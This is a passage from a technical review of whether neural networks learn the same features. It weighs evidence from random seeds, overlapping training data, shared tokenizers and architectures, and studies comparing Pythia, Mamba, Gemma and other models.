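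McCann concludes that the seeds learn the same features up to a rotation, and that this rotation is statistically indistinguishable from a uniformly random one. The reconstruction scores don't establish that the features are the same. In a much smaller model that McCann trained on sequences of brackets, random noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations scored between 0.94 and 0.98, while rotated activations from other seeds scored about 0.98 to 0.99. A high score therefore mostly requires the right overall spread of activations, and is weak evidence that the seeds share individual features.

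A better test is whether each feature is active on the same inputs in both models. In Pythia, the average correlation between a feature's activations in the two models was between 0.01 and 0.08 before the rotation and between 0.25 and 0.44 after it. Depending on the layer, 15% to 51% of features then had a correlation above 0.5. The rotation removes a good part of the disagreement between seeds, but a lot remains, and differences between autoencoders can't explain it because the same autoencoder was applied to both models.

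Another of McCann's results is hard to reconcile with a random rotation of the activations. He trained a separate autoencoder on each seed and compared their feature directions without rotating anything. At intermediate layers, at least 99% of features had a counterpart with a cosine similarity above 0.5, and the average similarity was above 0.9. A random rotation should have turned the feature directions too, and two random directions in 512 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.04.

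The match is also much closer than autoencoders with different seeds usually achieve on a *single* model. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) reports that only 1.1% to 3.9% of features match in that case, though it uses a stricter threshold of 0.7. One possible explanation is that McCann's autoencoders all started from the same weights and their directions moved little in training. The agreement would then come from the autoencoders' shared starting weights rather than from the models. In *Features of SAEs are universal*, a plainer account of the work, McCann asks readers to scrutinize in particular the claim that the rotation is random.

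More recent evidence suggests that the individual axes aren't completely arbitrary. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) compared Pythia-160M with a second seed of the same model and with eleven other language models. Using 627 sentences, they matched each unit in one model to the best-correlated unit in the other, then repeated this after random rotations. The average correlation was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 with rotated ones. The difference is tiny, but the original axes gave the higher correlation in all twelve comparisons, though these aren't independent because they all include Pythia-160M. McCann's test could easily miss such a small effect, because it examines the rotation's eigenvalues, which need not change when the axes line up slightly better than chance.

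*Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) reports that a rotation can also map between models trained separately on different languages, so its success is not limited to models that differ only in their random seed.

### Where seeds broke strong universality

The clearest disagreement between seeds comes from the small networks of Chughtai and colleagues. In their main experiment, a network has to combine two reorderings of five objects. It can do this by turning each of the 120 reorderings into a matrix, multiplying the two matrices, and identifying which reordering the product represents. Apart from a trivial one, there are six basic sets of matrices a network could use, which play the same role as the winding numbers k in clock arithmetic.

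Chughtai and colleagues trained 50 networks on this task, with the same architecture and data but different seeds. Networks most often used two of the six sets, but some used more. Two of the sets were common, three were less common, and one never appeared. The choice of building blocks also varied in tests on seven groups with four seeds each, which contradicts strong universality. Still, some sets are much more likely than others, so the choice is not completely arbitrary.

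Later work cast doubt even on the shared algorithm that had been the evidence for weak universality. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) reported an apparent counterexample in clock arithmetic, where some networks mainly use a second method. The "clock" method adds the two angles, whereas the "pizza" method averages the two points on the circle, which generally gives a point inside it. For reorderings, another team trained networks under the same conditions as Chughtai and colleagues and identified a different kind of circuit.

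In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that all these circuits are versions of one procedure, which resembles finding a number from its remainders. For example, if a number below 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. In the networks, each winding number likewise narrows the answer to a group of candidates, and the correct answer is the only one that belongs to every group. They found this pattern across seeds in transformers and simpler networks, with one to four layers.

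Their theory also explains why seeds choose different winding numbers. Suppose a network draws m winding numbers at random and adds up their scores for each possible answer. With n possible answers, the correct one beats every other by more than δm, with probability at least ρ, if

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

For n = 113, ρ = 0.95 and δ = 0.1, the right-hand side is about 5.7, so six winding numbers are enough. There are 56 to choose from, because k and 113 − k give the same scores. That makes more than 32 million possible sets of six. Nearly all of them would work, so there is little reason to expect two seeds to produce the same set.

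*On the geometry and topology of representations* goes further and concludes that the clock circuit does not occur naturally. In networks that were thought to use it, the activations form the same disc as in pizza networks. The paper bases this conclusion on hundreds of networks, but all of them were trained on clock arithmetic.

This later work strengthens the case for weak universality on these tasks. It does not support strong universality as Chughtai and colleagues define it, because the winding numbers still differ from seed to seed.

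### What five out of five means

Suppose a researcher names a feature in advance, trains five models that share a recipe (an architecture, a dataset and a set of training settings) but differ in random seed, and finds the feature in all five. If the feature forms in a share p of all runs of this recipe, the probability of finding it in all five is p⁵, which equals 5% when p is about 0.55. So at 95% confidence, the result supports only the claim that the feature forms in more than about 55% of runs of this recipe.

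Nine out of nine raises the bound to 72%. To support a rate above 95%, the researcher would need 59 seeds without an exception. If the feature is missing from one of five seeds, the bound drops to 34%. The same reasoning applies to absences, so the set of matrices that never appeared in 50 networks could still appear in up to 5.8% of runs.

Agreement across five seeds is weaker evidence that a feature is common if the researcher didn't name the feature in advance. If a thousand features each form in half of all runs, about 31 of them will appear in all five seeds by chance. Someone who searches for features common to the five models will find those 31 and may wrongly conclude that each forms in more than 55% of runs. Checking the features in new seeds can correct this mistake.

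Runs that differ only in random seed are independent samples of their training recipe, so each counts as a full observation in estimating p. But p is the success rate for that recipe alone. Even if all of a thousand seeds succeeded, the rate could still be zero in networks trained on other text.

### Why disagreement counts for more

Strong universality covers all models trained in similar ways, including those that differ only in their random seed, which are the most similar of all. A single feature that really differs between seeds would therefore refute it. Agreement between seeds does not prove it, because any cause the runs share could explain the agreement.

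However, a disagreement between seeds counts against universality only if the networks really differ. The low percentages for single neurons are not decisive, because two networks could spread the same feature over their neurons in different ways. Mismatched autoencoder features are also weak evidence, since *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found that features that vary with the autoencoder's own seed still lie in a region of activation space that reappears. One failed training run should not count for much either.

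The result on reorderings is more convincing than these. The task is simple enough that researchers can list the possible building blocks and check which ones a network uses. No change of coordinates can turn one of the basic sets of matrices into another, so a rotation can't account for the difference. But the result doesn't contradict the weak form of universality.

### Seeds as a control for larger changes

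Trott defends seed studies as a necessary first step, because findings that don't carry over between models that differ only in their seed are unlikely to carry over to anything else. A study can also use seeds to check an earlier result. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) searched two Pythia models for attention heads that may help resolve ambiguous words, then examined nine seeds of the smaller model to see whether the pattern was consistent.

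Comparisons between models that differ in more than their seed also need agreement across seeds as a control. Suppose two models trained on different corpora share 40% of their features. If two models trained on the same corpus with different seeds share 45%, changing the corpus made little difference, but if they share 90%, it made a large one.

The study by de Varda and colleagues includes two Pythia seeds as a control. Their correlation in the original axes was 0.30, the highest of any pair, compared with an average of 0.27 over all twelve pairs. Changing the model family, and usually the training data with it, therefore lowered this measure only slightly. But the measure stayed at about 0.25 after random rotations, so most of it does not depend on matching individual units.

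The control models, which differ only in their seed, have to be the same size as the models in the main comparison. Trott found that larger models developed more similarly, so two large models trained on different corpora could agree more than two small ones that differ only in their seed. Good controls for large models are therefore expensive to train. The new Pythia seeds only go up to 410 million parameters because of computing costs. When van der Wal and colleagues wrote in 2025, another team had trained a 7-billion-parameter model with ten different seeds but had not released the resulting models.

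## Shared training data

Models that differ only in their random seed learn from the same corpus, so that corpus could explain anything they agree on. Researchers can reduce this overlap in stages, first by training models on different documents from the same source, then by training them on documents from different sources.

Suppose two models were trained on the same documents and both have a medical neuron. The cause could be a few abstracts that appear many times in the corpus, the corpus's large share of medical text, or something that any large collection of English would contain. Training the models on separate halves of the corpus rules out the repeated abstracts, but both halves still contain a lot of medical text. Training them on two unrelated corpora also rules out the large share of medical text, provided the corpora differ in that respect. Even then, both models might have the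 neuron because of something else the two corpora have in common, or because of a cause outside the data, such as a shared architecture.

In practice, many pairs of models share only part of their training data. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* that GPT, Llama, PaLM and Phi models all learned from parts of Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. Any two of them may therefore have some documents in common.

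### Varying the overlap

To measure the effect of shared data, Li and colleagues trained pairs of models and controlled how much of their training data overlapped. For images, both models received training sets of the same size with the same classes. Within each class, a proportion α of the images appeared in both sets, and the rest appeared in only one. For text, they cut a corpus into 80 equal blocks and divided the blocks between the two models. The two training sets are identical at α = 1 and have no items in common at α = 0, though even then they come from the same source.

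The models were image classifiers, a network that compresses and reconstructs images, and small language models trained on Shakespeare or simple children's stories. There were ten pairs of models for each image training set and six for each text training set. Li and colleagues used CKA to compare the two models in each pair on new inputs from the training source and on unfamiliar kinds of input. For example, they also gave pictures of house numbers to the classifiers trained on photographs of objects.

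CKA rose steadily with overlap in nearly every setting, for both familiar and unfamiliar inputs. The few exceptions came from the network that reconstructs images, which Li and colleagues suspect was too small to learn rich representations. Even the pairs at α = 0 had a common data source, so the rise reflects only the additional effect of sharing identical examples.

Li and colleagues also varied the task by changing the labels on a fixed set of images, each containing a shape, a digit and a colour. With no overlap, one network learned to name the shape and the other the digit. With partial overlap, each learned two attributes, one of which they shared. With full overlap, both learned all three. CKA again rose with overlap, so a shared task can make networks more alike even when their images are identical. But the labels also became more detailed, from 8 or 10 classes with no overlap to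 800 with full overlap, and this may account for part of the rise.

Li and colleagues calculated the mutual information between overlap and CKA, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. It was 0.360 for data, 0.566 for tasks, and 0.747 when data and task overlap increased together. The higher figure for tasks doesn't show that a shared task matters more than shared data, because mutual information reflects how predictably similarity changes, not by how much. A tiny but perfectly regular increase can score higher than a large, erratic one. The figure for tasks also comes from a different collection of images.

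Overlap in training data did not always make models more similar. When Li and colleagues increased the number of classes, and with it the number of images, that two classifiers shared, two of the three sets of classifiers became less similar on familiar inputs. Both models in every pair had the same architecture, so the experiments can't show how strongly shared data would affect models of different designs.

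### Models that learned from the Pile

Retraining large language models at many levels of overlap would be very expensive. In *TokenPrint*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) instead compared 32 existing models, ranging from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters, whose histories are at least partly documented.

Wu and colleagues fixed a set of 250 prompts, such as "The capital of France is", on subjects from geography to programming before comparing any models. For each prompt, they list the 20 tokens that each model ranks as most likely to come next, usually as read from a layer close to the output. To compare two models, they divide the number of tokens on both lists by the number on at least one, then average the result over all the prompts.

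Some common tokens appear on many lists whatever the prompt, especially if two models use the same tokenizer. To correct for this, Wu and colleagues also compare one model's list for a prompt with the other model's list for a different prompt. They average the scores from 200 such mismatched pairs and subtract the result from the original score. The correction is about 0.09 for models with the same tokenizer and 0.05 for models with different ones.

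| Relationship between the models | Pairs | Original score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same training data, separate weights | 3 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Fine-tuned model and its base model | 3 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Larger and smaller models of one lineage | 36 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Successive generations from one developer | 30 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| None documented | 418 | 0.22 | 0.17 |

An original score of 0.48 means that two lists of 20 tokens typically share about 13, while 0.22 means they share about seven. The models trained on the same data inherited no weights from one another, yet they agreed at least as closely as fine-tuned models did with their base models.

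The top row of the table contains only three Pythia models of different sizes. They share a tokenizer, an architecture and a training recipe as well as a corpus, so the gap between 0.35 and 0.17 may overstate the effect of the corpus. But models with no documented relationship may well have trained on some of the same web pages, which would make the gap too small.

To separate the effect of the corpus from the other causes, Wu and colleagues added models from other projects that were trained on the Pile, the public text collection also used to train Pythia. They took these scores from the final output, and the three Pythia models had a corrected score of 0.43 with one another. GPT-NeoX-20B, which the same organisation built in a separate project, also scored 0.43 with Pythia, as did two RWKV models, which are recurrent networks rather than transformers. Four Cerebras-GPT models, from another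 organisation with its own tokenizer and training recipe, scored 0.35. Pairs with no documented relationship scored 0.15.

The agreement therefore persists when the organisation, tokenizer or architecture changes. Cerebras-GPT is the only clear test of a different tokenizer, because *TokenPrint* is inconsistent about whether RWKV's differs from Pythia's. Wu and colleagues suggest that the Cerebras score is lower because two tokenizers can split the same continuation into different tokens, which then don't match. That is plausible, but the organisation and the training recipe also changed.

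These comparisons involve 24 pairs, but every pair includes a Pythia model and there is only one corpus, so they amount to far fewer than 24 independent observations. They are good evidence that models trained on the Pile resemble one another. Testing whether this is true of corpora in general would require several corpora, each with several otherwise unrelated models. A few other pairs also suggest that models with related training data are more alike. GPT-2 and OPT, whose training data are known to be related, had an uncorrected score of 0.40, while Qwen and Pythia base models scored between 0.14 and 0.18.

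Wu and colleagues also tested whether the Pythia models agree because they read the text in the same order. A second set of Pythia models was trained on a version of the Pile without duplicates, in a different order. Models of different sizes had an uncorrected score of 0.463 within one set and 0.462 across the two, so the order made no detectable difference.

The other explanation, competence, can't account for the early agreement between two of the Pythia models. Kim and colleagues found that accurate models make similar errors, and two models that correctly predict the capital of France will both have "Paris" on their lists. But the two Pythia models already had a corrected score of 0.25 after 1,000 training steps, less than 1% of the total, when the right answer was among the top 20 tokens for only 2% of the factual prompts. Their agreement peaked at 0.43 by step 8,000 and ended at 0.34,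 while their agreement with a Qwen model stayed between 0.05 and 0.10. The tokenizer and architecture that the two Pythia models share may have contributed to their early agreement.

The scores can also identify a model's close relatives, but often not the exact model it was trained from. DeepSeek made a series of smaller models by training existing Qwen and Llama models on the outputs of its R1 model. For five of these, Wu and colleagues ranked 33 candidates by similarity to test whether the known base model came first. It came first for one model and second for the other four, behind a close relative such as another model fine-tuned from the same base.

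It was less successful with teachers. Wu and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3 as the teacher in this test. The Llama-based student gave the same first token as DeepSeek-V3 on 79% of prompts, compared with 69% for the Llama model without the student's training. But as a group, the students were not clearly distinguishable from other models (p = 0.13).

None of this shows that models with the same training data have the same features. Training rewards a language model for predicting the next tokens in its corpus, so two models that do this well on the Pile will produce similar lists even if they work quite differently inside. Wu and colleagues prove a related point, that no score computed from outputs can distinguish two histories that can lead to the same outputs. GPT-2 and OPT, which were trained separately, scored about the same as fine-tuned models and their base models.

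Lists from earlier layers were less informative about ancestry. A pair from the same lineage scored higher than a pair from different lineages about 90% of the time at the output, compared with 70% halfway through the network. The drop could mean that lineages differ less in their internal processing than in their predictions. It could also come from the method, because Wu and colleagues used the model's final output step to turn these layers' activations into tokens, and that step may work poorly on middle layers.

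### Different documents from one source

Models trained on separate samples from one source can still agree more often than they would if their answers were independent. In *Distributional Generalization*, Nakkiran and Bansal (2020) trained pairs of classifiers in the same way on separate random parts of a dataset. The two classifiers agreed with each other about as often as each was right. For two classifiers that choose among ten classes and are each right half the time, this pattern implies agreement on about 50% of images. If their answers were independent and their mistakes spread evenly across the wrong classes, they would agree on about 28%.

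The data did not fit the simple explanation that some images are easy for every classifier and the rest are guesswork. The rule also held approximately for decision trees on 92 other tasks, so it does not depend on anything specific to neural networks. It broke down on inputs from outside the training source, as one would expect if the agreement depends on that source.

*Generalization in Diffusion Models Arises from Geometry-Adaptive Harmonic Representations* (Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues, 2023) studies denoisers, which are networks trained to recover a clean image from a version with random noise added. A diffusion model generates new images by starting from noise and applying a denoiser repeatedly.

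Kadkhodaie and colleagues reduced photographs of celebrities' faces to 80 by 80 pixels and removed near-duplicates. They trained two denoisers on separate sets of these photographs, then had both generate a face from the same starting noise. They repeated this with sets of one to 100,000 photographs.

- With up to 100 photographs each, the networks memorised. Each one produced near-copies of pictures from its own training set.
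- With 1,000, they produced faces that resembled a training picture but were distorted in places.
- With 100,000, the two networks produced nearly identical faces, which no longer resembled the pictures in either training set.

Kadkhodaie and colleagues conclude that the two networks had learned nearly the same function, though some starting noise still led them to different faces. They got similar results with photographs of bedrooms and with a second architecture. In one test, training each network on 20,000 bedroom pictures of 32 by 32 pixels was enough to get such a result.

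The two networks shared no training photographs, so memorisation can't explain their agreement. Networks with the same architecture and data source still disagreed when each was trained on only 100 photographs, so sharing both doesn't guarantee agreement when the training sets are small.

Networks trained on separate samples could still agree because the samples come from the same source. Two random samples of 100,000 from one collection of celebrity portraits have almost the same statistics. *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models* (2026) provides evidence that this similarity affects how much networks agree. The researchers trained two types of network on each of two separate sets of 30,000 faces. For comparison, they used a linear model, which can learn only the average image and how pairs of pixels vary together. The linear model gave nearly identical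 outputs for the two sets, and they looked somewhat like the networks' outputs. When the researchers instead used sets with mismatched statistics, the networks agreed markedly less.

Simple statistics do not fully explain the consistency between the two sets. Faces closer to the linear model's output tended to be more consistent, but the correlation was only 0.24.

The two denoisers in each pair also had the same architecture, which could contribute to their agreement. Kadkhodaie and colleagues found that such networks have built-in biases. They trained one on pictures of disks that varied in only five ways, including position, size and brightness. When there is little noise, an ideal denoiser would keep only those five kinds of variation, but the network also kept wave-like patterns along the edge of the disk and in the background. In another test, they rearranged the pixels of every face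 image in the same way. The network performed much worse, even though rearranging the pixels removes no information, because its design suits images in which neighbouring pixels are related. Two networks with the same biases may therefore agree partly because they make the same errors.

The agreement also weakens for fine details. *Diffusion models under low-noise regime* (2025) reports that two models trained on separate sets of 100,000 faces diverge when they start from images with only a little noise. The models learned the same overall structure of faces but differ in the details.

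Kadkhodaie and colleagues' result is strong evidence that enough data from one source can largely determine what a network computes. It is weaker evidence about which features the network uses, because all these comparisons are between outputs, and the networks Chughtai and colleagues studied computed the same function with different internal parts.

### English and Chinese

Comparing models trained on different languages can rule out more, because their training texts are so different. In *The Same but Different*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-2 small, trained on English, with a language model trained on Chinese. They gave both models sentences to complete, such as "Susan and Mary went to the bar. Susan gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary", and translated them for the Chinese model.

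Earlier research had worked out how GPT-2 small does this. Some attention heads detect that a name occurs twice, others keep the model from attending to that name, and others copy the remaining name into the answer. Zhang and colleagues looked for this circuit in both models using path patching. In this method, researchers run a model on a normal sentence and an altered one, replace a head's output in the normal run with its output from the altered run, and measure how much the prediction changes.

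They found largely the same circuit in both models, with heads for each of these steps. However, GPT-2 has additional heads that make the correct name less likely. The Chinese model instead has a head that suppresses the repeated name, using information directly from the heads that detect the repetition. The Chinese model was also much less reliable, preferring the correct name to the wrong one in 84.5% of sentences, compared with 99.5% for GPT-2. It ranked the correct name above every other token in only 57.5%, compared with 97.5% for GPT-2.

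Neither shared documents nor peculiarities of English explain this result well. But Zhang and colleagues chose the two models because they have the same architecture and number of parameters, so the architecture could still be responsible. The Chinese model was also distilled from another Chinese model, so part of its circuit may come from that teacher rather than from Chinese text. Distillation alone would not explain why the circuit resembles one in an English model, but it makes it harder to know what the smaller model would have learned on its own.

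The researchers also interpreted the heads using categories from the earlier work on GPT-2, which makes similarities easier to notice than differences. They compared only one pair of models on one task, so the result is evidence of some convergence across languages, but not of how common it is.

The task is nearly identical in the two languages, but Zhang and colleagues also studied one that differs. English verbs usually change in the past tense ("walk" becomes "walked"), while Chinese verbs do not. In a single model that knows both languages, they found attention heads that were important for copying the verb in both, and other components that mattered mainly for English. Disabling several late feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, cut the model's accuracy on the English task from 97% to 47%. On the Chinese task, the share of sentences where the model ranked the right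 verb first fell only from about 25% to 24%. The model therefore used common components where the languages work alike and separate ones where they differ. If monolingual models do the same, English and Chinese models should converge only on tasks that have the same structure in both languages.

### Different collections of images

Convolutional networks process images by applying the same small filters at every position. In *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs*, Guth and Ménard (2024) compared the weights of these networks after training them on different image datasets.

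Guth and Ménard first examined the filters of networks trained on three image datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet). The networks had learned filters built from much the same set of basic patterns. These patterns did not depend on filter size, and they appeared even when the networks were trained on random labels instead of the correct ones.

Next, they looked at how each layer combines the information from its filters. They gave every network the same filters, based on the common patterns, and trained only the remaining weights. They then rotated the hidden layers of one network to match the other's as closely as possible and compared the main directions in the weights. A score of 0 corresponds to a random rotation, and 1 to the similarity expected if both networks' weights came from the same distribution.

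The early layers were very similar across datasets, including two sets of ImageNet images with no classes in common. The similarity gradually decreased in deeper layers, which Guth and Ménard expected because later layers have to specialise in particular classes. So whether networks trained on different images learn the same thing may depend on the layer.

In this second comparison, a network trained on the correct ImageNet labels and one trained on random labels for the same images had a similarity of only about 0.2. Two networks trained on different random labels were much more alike, at least up to the fifth layer. So in the early layers, scrambling the labels reduced similarity more than changing the images did. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that networks become more similar when their tasks overlap.

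We can't conclude that these networks converge whatever images they learn from, because the datasets all consist of photographs of familiar things such as animals and vehicles, which Guth and Ménard reduced to the same resolution. The networks also had the same architecture and, in the second comparison, identical filters. The similarity of the learned filters is more convincing in this last respect, because the networks developed those filters during training.

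### Does a shared world count against universality?

A defender of universality could object to treating all this common structure as a problem. Every dataset describes parts of the same world, in which objects have edges and people give each other drinks. If networks learn the same features because those features describe the world well, their agreement is what the Platonic Representation Hypothesis predicts. Discounting that agreement because both datasets describe the same world would remove the effect researchers want to detect.

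*Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) gives a version of this reply. It concedes that today's large models cannot have completely independent training data, but gives three reasons why shared data alone does not explain the agreement it reports. First, vision models and language models agree, although the former are trained on images and the latter on text. Second, models agree even when one was trained on ImageNet and another on images and captions from the web. Third, untrained networks with the same architectures show almost no agreement.

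The comparison of vision and language models is the strongest of these, since a photograph and a sentence have little in common except their subject. But people choose what to photograph and write about, and web pages often pair photographs with text. The untrained networks show only that architecture does not produce agreement without training. An architecture could still make training favor particular features, as Kadkhodaie and colleagues' experiments with disks suggest.

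Although the objection is right that structure in the world is a legitimate cause of convergence, it does not apply to structure that comes from how people collected the data. Medicine is part of the world, but whoever compiles a corpus decides how many medical abstracts to include. If a medical neuron forms only when these abstracts make up a tenth of the text, the neuron reflects that decision as much as it reflects medicine.

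Networks trained on data from the same world do not necessarily converge. Guth and Ménard's networks were trained on the same images but learned different weights when their labels differed. A network may learn only the parts of the world that help with its task, so universality across tasks is a stronger claim than universality across datasets.

Measuring a floor and a ceiling is one way to estimate how much agreement between models depends on the data source. *Lost but not erased* (2026) does this for speech models, in a study of whether a model retains traces of a language it learned first. The ceiling is the similarity between models trained on the same language. The floor is the similarity between models trained on different languages, with no recordings in common. Such models can still be somewhat alike, for example because some sounds are similar across languages. The study uses the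 floor only as a baseline to subtract, but the floor is more relevant than the ceiling to a test of universality because it measures similarity that shared recordings can't explain.

The *TokenPrint* scores allow a rough estimate of how much agreement comes from shared training data. Cerebras-GPT and Pythia scored 0.35, compared with 0.15 for pairs with no documented relationship. If these pairs were otherwise comparable, the shared corpus would account for the difference of 0.20, more than half of the agreement between the two models. A shared world could explain at most the remaining 0.15, and probably less, because some of the models with no documented relationship were likely trained on many of the same web pages.

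## Shared tokenizer and shared architecture

Two models trained on different texts may still share a tokenizer and an architecture. Shared data can make models alike even when their tokenizers or architectures differ, as the models trained on the Pile showed. To test whether a shared tokenizer or architecture also makes models alike, researchers have to change one of them and keep everything else the same. Few studies do this, and some cited as evidence of broad universality vary less than their summaries suggest.

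### How they can produce agreement

Each token is an entry in the tokenizer's fixed vocabulary, and the model starts from a vector for that entry, called its embedding. Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, who trained models with different tokenizers for *TokSuite* (2026), give the example of "dogs", which some tokenizers treat as one token and others split into "dog" and "s". A model that reads two tokens has to combine the animal with the plural ending, so it has a use for a feature that marks "s" as a plural. A model that reads "dogs" as one token doesn't need that feature for this word.

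Two models that share a tokenizer have to solve the same small problems early in their processing, so they are likely to develop the same low-level features. The simplest of these are active on a single token. If two models each have a feature for the token "in", these features will correlate almost perfectly, even if the models use them very differently. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026), which analyses 3.9 million features from six models, describes single-token features as the case where matching between different kinds of autoencoder is exact.

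Developers often reuse tokenizers, so models from separate organisations may share one. OPT uses GPT-2's tokenizer, and Pythia uses the one from GPT-NeoX-20B. A shared tokenizer and related training data may explain why GPT-2 and OPT make such similar predictions.

Studies that pair features by their activity on the same tokens can't show what happens without a common tokenizer, because the method requires one.

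A shared architecture can make two networks agree by limiting what they can compute. For example, an attention head that looks at the previous token can only form in a network with attention heads. Even when the architecture allows many solutions, both networks may end up with the one it makes easiest to learn.

### A transformer and a Mamba model

*Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known test of a change in architecture. It compared Pythia-160M, a transformer, with Mamba-130M. Mamba keeps a running summary of the text, called its state, and updates it at every token instead of using attention heads.

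According to Wang and colleagues, Mamba and Pythia use the same tokenizer and were both trained on the Pile. Both also pass vectors of 768 numbers between layers, although Mamba has 24 layers and Pythia has 12. The comparison therefore changes the architecture and the starting weights but not the corpus or the tokenizer.

Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 24,576 features on each layer of Pythia and Mamba. They ran a million tokens through both models and found, for each Pythia feature, the most strongly correlated Mamba feature in any layer. To interpret the average correlation, they repeated the search with smaller changes than the switch in architecture, and with random features that were active equally rarely.

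| What the Pythia features were compared with | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| A second set of autoencoders for the same Pythia model | 0.806 |
| A Pythia model with a different seed | 0.725 |
| The Mamba model | 0.681 |
| Random features | below 0.2 |

Changing the architecture lowered the average correlation by only 0.044 more than changing the seed did. For more than 60% of Pythia features, the two correlations differed by less than 0.05. The gap was similar, at 0.055, between models with 2.8 billion parameters. Retraining only the autoencoders had a larger effect, leaving the average 0.194 short of a perfect match.

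These averages depend heavily on how many simple features a model has. When Wang and colleagues searched in the other direction, from Mamba to Pythia, the average was 0.74, slightly higher than the 0.71 to 0.72 between two Pythia models. Mamba is unlikely to resemble Pythia more than another Pythia does. Wang and colleagues attribute the higher average to Mamba having a larger share of simple features, which match well.

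Features with a correlation near 1 are typically active only on individual tokens, such as a prefix, a digit or a punctuation mark. More than a quarter of Pythia features had a match above 0.95, so token features probably contribute a good deal to the average. Complex features usually scored between 0.3 and 0.8. Two features for the same theme can have a lower correlation because they respond more strongly to different examples. Wang and colleagues therefore could not tell which complex features really differed. They identified no feature specific to one architecture.

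Subtracting the score for the second Pythia model removes the effect of simple features from the estimate for architecture. But it can't show how much agreement comes from the tokenizer or the corpus, because all three models share both. The random features don't help either, since they are unrelated to the text. A more informative baseline would be how well the current token alone predicts each feature.

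The small effect also may not hold for other architectures. Wang and colleagues added RWKV-169M, which they describe as a hybrid of a recurrent network and a transformer. Pythia's features had an average best correlation of 0.61 with RWKV's, and RWKV's had only 0.49 with Pythia's. Both are well below the figures for two Pythia models. The loss of similarity was clearly larger with RWKV than with Mamba, although Wang and colleagues describe the results for the three models as consistent.

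### One algorithm with a delay

Wang and colleagues also compared the circuit that language models use to predict repeated text. If a text contains "Harry Potter" and later "Harry", a model can predict "Potter" by finding what followed "Harry" the first time. In transformers, one attention head marks each token with the token before it. A later head, called an induction head, uses this mark to find "Potter".

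Mamba has to do this without attention heads. Wang and colleagues used path patching and found that the state in layer 17 mattered most. Before the model updates the state, a small filter mixes each token with its closest neighbours. The filter combines "Harry" and "Potter", and the model writes the pair into its state. When "Harry" appears again, the model retrieves "Potter" from the state.

The pair enters the state one token late, at whatever word follows "Potter", though nothing in the architecture requires this delay. Wang and colleagues found the same tendency in early work on another task and don't know why it occurs.

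The two circuits use the same algorithm, linking each token to the one before it and looking up the link later, but their components and timing differ. This is good evidence for weak universality as Chughtai and colleagues define it, because the architectures move information between tokens in such different ways. The shared tokenizer is also a less convincing explanation here than it is for single-token features, because the circuit has to work with whichever tokens repeat. The Pile could still have encouraged both models to learn the circuit, although repeated names and phrases occur in almost any text. However, Wang and colleagues did not measure how similar the circuits are, and they compared only one circuit in detail.

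### Pairs from one family

Lan and colleagues tested whether the features of two models have a similar arrangement, even if the features themselves are not identical. Their paper lists eight comparisons. One compares a model with a randomised copy of itself, and another stays within a single model. The other six are:

- Pythia-70m and Pythia-160m
- Gemma-1-2B and Gemma-2-2B
- Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B
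- Gemma-2-9B and its instruction-tuned version
- Gemma-1-2B and its instruction-tuned version
- Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B

All the models are transformers, and the two models in each pair come from the same developer's family and use the same tokenizer. They differ in size, generation or fine-tuning. The Pythia models were also trained on the same corpus, and the two instruction-tuned models started from the weights of the base models they were compared with. Lan and colleagues had no control over the training data of the Gemma and Llama models, but a developer may well reuse much of its data between generations.

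For each pair of models, Lan and colleagues matched features that were active on the same tokens. They discarded matches that mainly involved spaces or punctuation, and kept a match only if the two features shared at least one of their five most activating tokens. These filters typically left about 20% of the matches. They then compared how the matched features' directions were arranged. Their main score, SVCCA, is the average correlation between linear combinations of the directions in each model, chosen to correlate as strongly as possible.

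The score between layer 11 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random matches. A stricter score based on the distances between features was only 0.195, though random matches scored almost zero. Some groups of related features were also arranged similarly. The two Pythia models scored 0.83 on 24 emotion features, compared with 0.15 after shuffling. Country features in the two 2B Gemma models did not pass this test (p = 0.07).

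The random matches are a good control for whether the pairing carries information. They cannot control for the tokenizer, because both the matching and the filter use shared tokens. They also cannot control for the corpus, because two models trained on text where "January" and "February" appear in similar sentences may both place the corresponding features close together.

Lan and colleagues partly tested whether the tokens alone could explain the result. They replaced all of Pythia-70m's weights except the embeddings with random numbers, then compared the randomized model's features with those of the trained model. The scores were very low, and only about 1% of matches survived the filters, so the tokens and their embeddings are probably not enough to produce the similarity. But the autoencoders for this test were trained on about 1% as much text as the public Pythia ones, and few of their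 matches survived even between trained models. Their lower quality therefore explains part of the contrast with the main results.

Lan and colleagues acknowledge that they studied similar models with the same tokenizer. Later summaries can omit this limit. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) cites their work and Wang and colleagues' as showing high similarity across "varying architectures, sizes, and training regimes". The two papers together vary all three, but the main comparison between architectures used the same corpus and tokenizer, and the comparisons of sizes and training stayed within model families. Neither paper tests whether features remain similar when the tokenizer changes.

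### A pattern that needs no model

Number features allow a more detailed test because researchers can state exactly what a model should represent. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examines the embeddings of the numbers from 0 to 999, each of which is one token in Llama 3's tokenizer, for patterns that repeat at regular intervals along the number line. For instance, a pattern with period 10 makes the embeddings of 7, 17 and 27 alike in some respect.

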